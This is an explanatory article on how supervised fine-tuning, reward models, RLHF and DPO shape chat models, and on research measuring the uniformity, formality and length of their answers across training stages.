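# Why preference-tuned chat models give uniform, formal and long answers

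## How does preference-based fine-tuning turn human choices into a chat model?

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is all the training after that first stage. In one part of post-training, the model learns to reproduce examples of good answers. In another part, preference-based fine-tuning, people (or, increasingly, other models) see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then makes answers of the preferred sort more likely. Users complain that chat models' answers sound alike, are stiff and formal, and run long. Researchers disagree about which part of the training is responsible.

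An early example of a long, formal answer appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, and prints some of its answers beside those of its base model, GPT-3. One prompt asks what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. In GPT-3's nonsensical 30-word answer, the pumpkin is a strong magnet that pulls the cannonball in, and the ball bounces off. InstructGPT's 97-word answer opens "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen", lists factors that might matter (including the distance between ball and pumpkin at the moment of impact), and ends with possible outcomes ranging from a pumpkin on the ground to an obliterated one.

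The length and formal tone are obvious, but seeing the uniformity takes a second prompt. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied "There is no clear answer to this question", then described what some experts believe and what other theories propose, and said that each individual must decide. These examples illustrate the pattern but don't measure it. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to show InstructGPT's mistakes, and they did nothing to put GPT-3 into a question-answering mode. The pumpkin very probably explodes, so InstructGPT dodges an easy question there, but its answer is still better than GPT-3's.

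### Example answers

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, it draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure makes it answer questions. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, replies in a full sentence and adds the dates of Bush's time in office, which Lambert had not requested.

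Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces most of that change. People write the answers an assistant should give, and training raises the probability of each token in them by minimizing a loss, which is minus the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The model therefore picks up whatever the examples have in common, whether in content, layout, tone or length. For InstructGPT, contractors supplied examples for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model on them for sixteen passes. The model got worse at predicting unseen examples after one pass, but OpenAI kept training because people preferred the answers of the longer-trained versions.

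The human trainers who wrote both sides of ChatGPT's sample conversations had model-written suggestions to help them (OpenAI, 2022). In current open pipelines, models write most of the examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish both the training data and the intermediate versions. Olmo 3's reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary chat version started from the reasoning version and was trained further on examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A chat model can therefore pick up other models' mannerisms before any preference labels are used.

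### From choices to a score

The next step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The full set covered 33,000 prompts. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI mostly had only one labeller judge each comparison.

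The labellers' choices did not reflect their taste alone, because OpenAI's researchers gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that these instructions explain the hedging about the pumpkin, though they did not test this. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, so labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the model trained on their choices may have learned the same preference. Lambert notes that much of what is still called human feedback now comes from AI, and the data for Olmo 3's chat version includes pairs of answers that a GPT model judged.

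Labellers cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a substitute, the reward model. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To connect that number with the labels, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

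P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) shows that the prediction depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B), which is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller picks A. If 60% of labellers prefer A and 40% prefer B, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the gap is ln(1.5), about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. OpenAI chose one by shifting the scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero.

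Training adjusts the reward model so that the winning answer in each pair scores above the losing one. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the winner. A pair with one label records only that A won, not the figure of 60%, so the reward model's estimate of how strongly people prefer A depends on thousands of other pairs with other prompts. That estimate is imperfect. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models correctly predicted about 72% of choices by labellers they had trained on and about 70% of choices by the group left out.

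The formula also leaves out labellers' reasons. A labeller may have chosen A because it was correct, tidy or long, but all these reasons are combined into one score. The choices of the four in ten labellers who preferred B only reduce the gap between the two scores.

### From a score to a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the SFT model further. The SFT model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (PPO for InstructGPT and ChatGPT) adjusts the SFT model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs prompts but no new labels. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for it.

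Left to itself, the procedure would drive the chat model towards anything the reward model happens to score highly, including text unlike any that labellers ever judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started from, the reference model, which is normally the SFT model. The objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the chat model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the log-probability of an answer under the chat model minus its log-probability under the reference model, averaged over answers the chat model writes. The number β sets how strongly the chat model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says this penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate,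 preserves variety and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. By this account, the objective already contains a safeguard against uniform answers.

This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible chat model gives the answer the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words: start from the probability that the reference model gave the answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". With β equal to 1, a reward advantage of 0.41 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 1.5. A smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty, makes the tilt steeper and concentrates the probability on the answers with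 the highest scores.

Because the formula includes the reference model's probabilities, an answer that SFT has left with almost no probability becomes common again only if its reward is very large, and an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with the range of answers that remains after training on the examples. The formula describes a perfect optimiser, though, and real training only approaches that result.

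Rafailov and colleagues used the same equation to remove the need for a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the equation to express the reward in terms of the best chat model. The reward equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Developers can then train the chat model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training adjusts the model most on pairs that it currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO takes far less computation than the full procedure, and Lambert, who has built several open models with it, estimates that it achieves about 80% or more of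 the full procedure's final performance.

Recent recipes often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. Many of them drop the KL penalty. Olmo 3 is trained on preferences with DPO and then goes through such a stage without the penalty, and Lambert lists GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3 among those trained without it. The exact solution no longer applies without the penalty, so an argument based on that formula covers RLHF and DPO but supports few conclusions about these later stages.

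### Where each suspect acts

The pipeline offers four places where uniformity, formality or length could get in.

| Stage | Suspect | How it could cause the symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | The model copies the tone, length and narrow range of a few writers or teacher models |
| Preference pairs | Labelling | Labellers pick longer, more formal or more familiar answers |
| Reward model | Reward model | The score exaggerates a mild preference, or rewards a feature that merely accompanied the better answers |
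| RLHF or DPO | Objective or loss | Training piles probability onto the top-scoring answers even when the scores are right, or the formula treats long and short answers differently |

Discussions of the subject have usually focused on the last three. The example answers belong on the list because of recent evidence. For example, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that the more closely a model fitted its example answers, the less varied its own writing became, even though the experiment used no preference labels.

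The possible causes are hard to separate in practice. A teacher model that writes examples has usually been through preference training itself, so a new model trained on those examples can pick up the tastes of labellers from years earlier. DPO folds the reward model into the loss, which leaves no separate score to inspect. Uniformity, formality and length also need not have the same cause. A preference among labellers for long answers would explain why chat models write at length, but not why their answers so often begin with "There is no clear answer".

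### Where the question came from

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it acknowledged in the announcement that the model "is often excessively verbose and overuses certain phrases". It attributed this to bias in the training data, since "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and to "well-known over-optimization issues". In the table's terms, OpenAI blamed both the labelling and optimizing too hard against the reward model. It gave no figures for either cause and did not mention formality.

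Over-optimization is when training keeps raising the score after the answers have stopped improving. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert gives verbose, confident-sounding answers as an example. He calls it an open research question which errors in the training process cause such failures.

That same month, the forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) drew attention to uniformity. It compared the base model GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, a post-trained model that OpenAI then sold. When asked "Are bugs real?", the base model gave varied replies. The post-trained model replied nearly the same way every time, that there is no one answer to this question, and it often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. The term "mode collapse", borrowed from work on image generators, describes this extreme uniformity.

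The post's title originally blamed RLHF, but janus added a correction at the top after learning that text-davinci-002 had not gone through it. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the method as SFT on human-written examples and highly rated model answers. A later forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in this model than in OpenAI's RLHF model. The most famous early evidence against reinforcement learning therefore came from a model whose final training did not use it. Labellers still influenced that training, because their ratings decided which model answers became examples. If any of those answers came from an RLHF model, text-davinci-002 could have learned that model's habits from them.

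In May 2024, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, whether all chatbots have the same formal, dull way of speaking because of the raters or because of the loss function. Schulman mostly talked about the labels. He thought some labellers might be pasting their tasks into a favourite chatbot and submitting its reply, which would make different companies' models more alike. He also thought labelling one message at a time might favour length, because a short reply or a clarifying question looks incomplete next to one that covers every possibility. But he said people also really do like bullet points and big dumps of information, and it was "not completely clear" how much of the style was a quirk of the training and how much was what people wanted.

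## How uniform, formal and long are chat-model answers?

InstructGPT's answers about pumpkins and socks are anecdotes, but since 2024 several research groups have measured how often chat models repeat themselves, how their grammar differs from people's, and how much they write when one word would do. The results mostly support the complaints, although "formal" describes the style only loosely, and some recent models answer simple factual questions in about a sentence.

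### Uniformity

Answers can be alike in three ways. A model may give nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question, it may reuse phrases and names in answers to different questions, and models from rival companies may give similar answers. Someone who never repeats a question will notice only the reused phrases, but a teacher reading thirty chatbot-written essays on one topic will also notice how similar the essays are as a whole.

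In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023. All five replies they print recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist three times, Luna Cascade once and Luna Mist once. The people's suggestions included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg.

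Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 and took 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from 20 chat models, then counted how many of the ten were different. Two answers count as different only if someone who had read one would probably gain something from reading the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names does not count. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them to sort the remaining answers.

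All the Claude, GPT and Gemini models averaged fewer than three different answers out of ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average, 1.76, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Small models varied more. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 in its 2-billion-parameter version and 3.03 in its 27-billion-parameter version. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the highest average, 6.74, but many of its answers were poor. It fell below GPT-4o on a second score, which counts only new answers and weights them by quality.

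These counts are approximate. The classifier agreed with human judgement on 79% of test pairs in the paper's main text and 71% in its appendix, so small gaps between models mean little. The human comparison covers only 100 prompts, and the eight people who answered them were the paper's own authors. They all work or study at one institution, which probably makes their answers more alike than those of eight strangers, but their answers still varied more than those of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. When the researchers left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the people's variety, so the models can produce other answers but seldom do unless asked.

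Comparing one model with eight people is also somewhat unfair. As Zhang and colleagues point out, any one person would probably recommend the same car every time.

#### Measuring similarity without a judge

To count different answers, a person or a classifier must decide what "different" means. Older measures avoid this by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and rate two answers as more alike the more n-grams they share. But "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like a stream" have no two-word run in common, so a measure based on two-word runs treats them as completely different even though they express the same idea.

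Vocabulary counts can even make uniform answers look varied, because a model can use a rich vocabulary in every answer and still write much the same answer each time. In *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, one group of model-written texts scored about 191 on a measure of lexical diversity (how seldom a text repeats its words), against 97 for comparable human texts. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Zamaraeva et al., 2026) cites a similar result for base models, whose news articles had a more varied vocabulary but less varied grammar than journalists' articles.

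Embeddings handle paraphrase better. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score for two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other.

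In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied this score to more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, picked 100, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Different models' answers to the same request were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

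Comparing a similarity of 0.8 with the 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests exaggerates the repetition, because two answers about time will share vocabulary and subject matter whatever they say about it. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

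Schaeffer and colleagues also collected answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. The original measurement therefore replicates on newer models, though its meaning is disputed.

The best-known example in Jiang and colleagues' paper is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". On a two-dimensional plot, the answers appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 750 new answers and note what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6% (an answer could contain more than one comparison). Many other comparisons were rarer, such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' study. So rivers were the only popular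 comparison, although the plot appeared to show two popular comparisons.

Repetition was unusually easy to find in answers about time, though. Across twelve topics that included love, travel and the internet, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows what share would do so today if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped it because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the paid participants' answers.

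Uniformity is the best documented of the three symptoms, at least among one model's answers to the same prompt. Researchers have found it with different measures in dozens of models, and again in newer ones. They still lack a large, trustworthy set of human answers to the same prompts for comparison.

#### Across models and across prompts

The evidence that rival models agree with each other is weaker. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, took the 50 most similar, and found that these came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 independent writers answering the same question.

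Embeddings are nearly useless for measuring repetition across prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to different prompts had an embedding similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models wrote them. A repeated phrase such as InstructGPT's "There is no clear answer" would barely affect the score, because an embedding mostly reflects a text's topic.

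Researchers who want to catch such habits have to count something specific. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, counted the names of characters in stories by 20 models in four languages. If a name i belongs to c_i of the N characters that a model invents, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is

Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

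With ordinary prompts, this chance averaged 7.3%, as it would if a model had only about 14 names and used them equally often. Elara and Elias were among the most common names. Forbidding the most common ones mostly led the models to overuse others.

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

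### Formality

Linguists measure formality by counting grammatical features that are common in formal writing and rare in conversation. These include nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" or "robustness"), participial clauses such as "leaning on his agility", and long strings of nouns. Contractions and personal pronouns suggest informality. Douglas Biber developed a standard list of several dozen such features in the 1980s.

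Reinhart, Markey and colleagues used 66 linguistic features to compare human and model writing in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). They started with 12,000 human texts, including podcast transcripts, news, fiction and academic papers. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author wrote next. After they removed texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable reply, 8,290 remained.

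GPT-4o used participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human writers, used nominalisations 2.1 times as often, and joined phrases with "and" nearly twice as often. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 showed similar patterns, while the base versions stayed much closer to the human rates. The larger models were no more human-like than the smaller ones. Because each chat version was trained from the matching base model, Reinhart and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, their term for post-training. Their comparison can't show which part of that training is responsible.

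Reinhart and colleagues call the style they found noun-heavy and informationally dense, which fits better than "formal". GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent, a familiar mark of official prose, only about half as often as people did. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Those words are more typical of overwritten fiction than of official reports.

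Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test with 16 models in English and Czech. In English, most models shifted from a conversational style towards an informational one. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best, with continuations that differed from the human ones about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. In Czech, every model differed more from the human texts than it did in English, and most of the base models could not produce usable text.

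Some of the style comes from the instructions a model receives when it is used, rather than from its training. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short instruction.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that model-written essays had 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than human-written essays. GPT-5 mini made the most extreme changes, raising the number of nouns by 27% and cutting pronouns by 61%. People revising essays usually changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5%.

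Formality, however, is the least well documented of the three traits in ordinary chat. The two largest studies tested models on continuing someone else's text, which base models are trained to do but people don't usually ask of a chatbot. These studies show that chat models are bad at imitating other styles, but they don't measure how formal a typical answer to an everyday question is.

#### "Not X but Y"

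Set phrases are another part of the style. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studied one of the best known, in which a writer denies one description to put forward a grander one: "This is not a course. It is a journey." Classical rhetoric calls this device epanorthosis. Boggia counted its uses per 10,000 words in human texts and in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude.

| Type of writing | People | Claude models |
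|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal question and answer | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essay | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speech | 14.9 | 33.5 |

The models overused the device in speeches and underused it in informal answers. Only these two differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and Boggia says neither would remain significant after a correction for running seven tests. The human speeches are also old, and include some by Lincoln and Jefferson.

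The counts may also be inaccurate. When an Italian version of Boggia's detector was checked, about 82% of its hits in model text were correct, but only 17% in human text, where most hits were ordinary uses of words like "but". If the English version made errors at the same rates, the true figures for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, and the underuse would largely disappear. The gap for speeches would grow to about elevenfold. This rough calculation suggests that the evidence for overuse is stronger than the evidence for underuse. Boggia blames preference training for the habit, but did not test a base model and acknowledges that the measurements can't establish the cause.

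### Length

A long answer is only a fault if a shorter one would have done. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. The prompts are of three types. Some are unclear messages, such as "help" or a row of dots, where the best reply is a brief question. Others are factual questions with a single answer, and the rest are requests for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still correct and clear, then counted how many more characters a model used. A model's score is the average of its medians for the three types. The table shows a few of the 76 results.

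| Model | Unclear message | Factual question | One line of code | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

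An excess of 50 characters on a factual question is roughly the difference between a one-word answer and a full sentence. The shortest reply to "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" is "Jupiter", which has seven characters. The sentence "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50, an excess of 43. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 therefore typically give about one full sentence. DeepSeek V3.2 added a list of facts about Jupiter's size, mass and Great Red Spot, then a summary.

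Even models that were otherwise brief gave longer answers when the message was unclear. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash described the number's significance in science, sport and fiction, and then asked whether the user was just testing it.

Models by the same company can differ widely. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had the worst score of all 76 models, and its successor GLM-4.7 had the fourth best. Making models more capable evidently doesn't have to make their answers longer. Borisov and colleagues found only a weak tendency for newer models to write more, although GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the early days of ChatGPT, had the best score. The correlation with release date was 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

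The benchmark covers models available at the end of 2025 and doesn't test requests that need a long answer. It leaves out base models, so it can't show that training made the models wordier. It also leaves out human answers, so it can't show that the models are wordier than a helpful person would be, and most people would also reply to "help" with more than the bare minimum.

#### How length distorts measures of uniformity

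Length also affects how varied a set of answers appears to be. A common measure of variety takes all the words in a set of answers and divides the number of different words by the total. Here are three made-up pairs of answers to the prompt about time:

| Pair of answers | Number of ideas | Different words / all words |
|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river." / "Time is a thief." | 2 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| The same two, each followed by "Let me know if you want another metaphor." | 2 | 13/24 = 0.54 |
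| "Time is a river that carries us all to the same sea." / "Time is a river, and nobody steps in it twice." | 1 | 18/22 = 0.82 |

Adding a stock ending makes the first pair look less varied, although the ideas are the same. The last pair scores highest despite having only one idea, because its longer sentences leave room for different words. In larger sets of answers, long texts tend to score lower because they repeat words like "the" and "of". Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Deshpande and colleagues showing that common measures of variety favour short texts.

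Embedding-based measures of variety can also shift without much change in the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one such measure more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. If post-training makes answers longer, a measure based on words may show a change in variety when only the length has changed, or miss a real change in variety. A fair comparison of a model before and after a stage of training needs answers of similar length, or a count of the ideas in them.

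## At which stage of training do the changes appear?

Most companies release only their finished chat models. A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI with its Olmo models, also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can give the same prompts to the base model, the SFT model and the later versions, and see when the answers change. In most of these comparisons, the answers lose more variety during SFT than at any later stage. It is harder to tell when the answers become more formal, because a base model's style depends heavily on the prompt, but preference training seems to add to the formality. Researchers have learned little about length from these comparisons.

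### The early case against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on human-written summaries and then by RLHF. Each version generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording and in meaning. A third measure, how often sentences contradict each other, showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

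To test whether the reward model was responsible, Kirk and colleagues also used it without further training. They drew 16 summaries from the SFT model for each post and kept the one with the highest score. Across different posts, these summaries were at least about as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's. Choosing summaries by reward score alone therefore doesn't explain the slight drop in variety across posts. They also tried a heavier KL penalty, which is supposed to prevent uniform answers, but variety fell further.

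Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF only with SFT, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model, though later papers often cite the work as evidence that RLHF makes models uniform. In preliminary tests on instruction following, which is closer to what a chatbot does, they found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer ones.

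### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues did include the base model. They compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested opinions. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt. They measured variety mainly by the average distance between the answers' embeddings. This distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think, the finished reasoning model, and 0.11 in Instruct, the ordinary chat model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

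| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero is a set of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference pairs.

Instruct's developers started from Think after SFT, not from the base model. At that point Think had kept 38% of the base model's variety, and training it on new examples raised the figure to 62%. The −38 in the Instruct row is therefore the part of Think's loss that remained after Instruct's own SFT stage. DPO then cut the figure to 39%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 34%. Even for Instruct, the largest single loss came from training on Think's examples.

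One round of SFT removed 62 points and another restored 24, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than SFT itself. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the number of sources explains the difference, since two models wrote all of Think's examples, while Instruct's came from several sources. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the number of sources. Instruct's examples also left out written reasoning and added function calls (requests to run outside software), and any further training might have made such a uniform model more varied.

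DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, and it slightly increased Think's variety on three mathematics and coding tasks. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think had little variety left for DPO to remove. If the preferred and rejected answers both resemble what a model already writes, DPO is likely to change the model less. But the two models also trained on different pairs, and some of Instruct's came from a GPT judge, so the starting point may not fully explain the difference.

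Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made Think's answers slightly more varied on most tasks. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, probably because it concentrated the answers on one successful method. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a similar narrowing in Tulu 3.1 on competition mathematics. After 2,400 steps of this training, the model was more likely than its DPO predecessor to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256, presumably because the DPO version tried a wider range of approaches.

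RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm by itself, because these models had barely improved on the base model. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. It isn't surprising that models that changed so little kept their variety. Their training also used no human preferences, so the result can't rule out that RLHF reduces variety.

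#### Reasoning and wrong answers

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, which might make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on the two worst-affected tasks, but the answers were about as uniform as before. Stories became slightly more varied, and their diversity score rose by 0.046, after training had cut it from 0.54 to 0.20. Most of the uniformity therefore doesn't depend on the model reasoning first.

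Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so losing it does not hurt users. The base model gets about half of its GSM8K answers wrong, and wrong answers can differ in many ways, so a model that gets 15 out of 16 right will look more uniform for that reason alone. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among the correct answers separately, on six tasks that a program can check. When they excluded wrong answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on the coding test HumanEval, 38% on another coding test, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format.

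Most complaints about sameness concern requests with no correct answer, where nobody can make this split. When the researchers gave the models story prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the finished models. The model judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Why another study blames DPO

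Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reached a different conclusion after testing Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers.

| Model and stage | Questions with only one group | Average groups per question |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: base | 0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr: SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
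| Zephyr: DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3: base | 0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3: SFT | 0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3: DPO and verifiable rewards | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Neither Liu's results nor those for Tulu 3 support blaming DPO alone for the loss of variety. Liu blames DPO because the share of questions with a single group rose most at that stage, but that share amounts to three questions after SFT and eight after DPO. The average number of groups, which uses all 200 questions, fell by about 0.6 at each stage. In Tulu 3, variety fell slightly at SFT and then mostly came back.

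The two studies also measured different things. Liu compared answers by their pairs of adjacent characters. For example, "river" contains ri, iv, ve and er, and "rivers" contains the same four plus rs, so the words share four of five pairs and have a similarity of 0.8. Two answers went into the same group if their similarity was at least 0.4, or if other answers linked them. Like n-gram counts, this measure can miss an idea that two answers share but express in different words.

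A measure based on spelling could miss much of what SFT did to Olmo, because Karouzos and colleagues found that the narrowing was mostly in meaning. In Think's stories, the variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the variety of meaning fell by more than half. Liu saw a similar gap in Qwen3-14B, a larger chat model. When answers were grouped by character pairs, 40% of questions had a single group, compared with 79% when they were grouped by embeddings.

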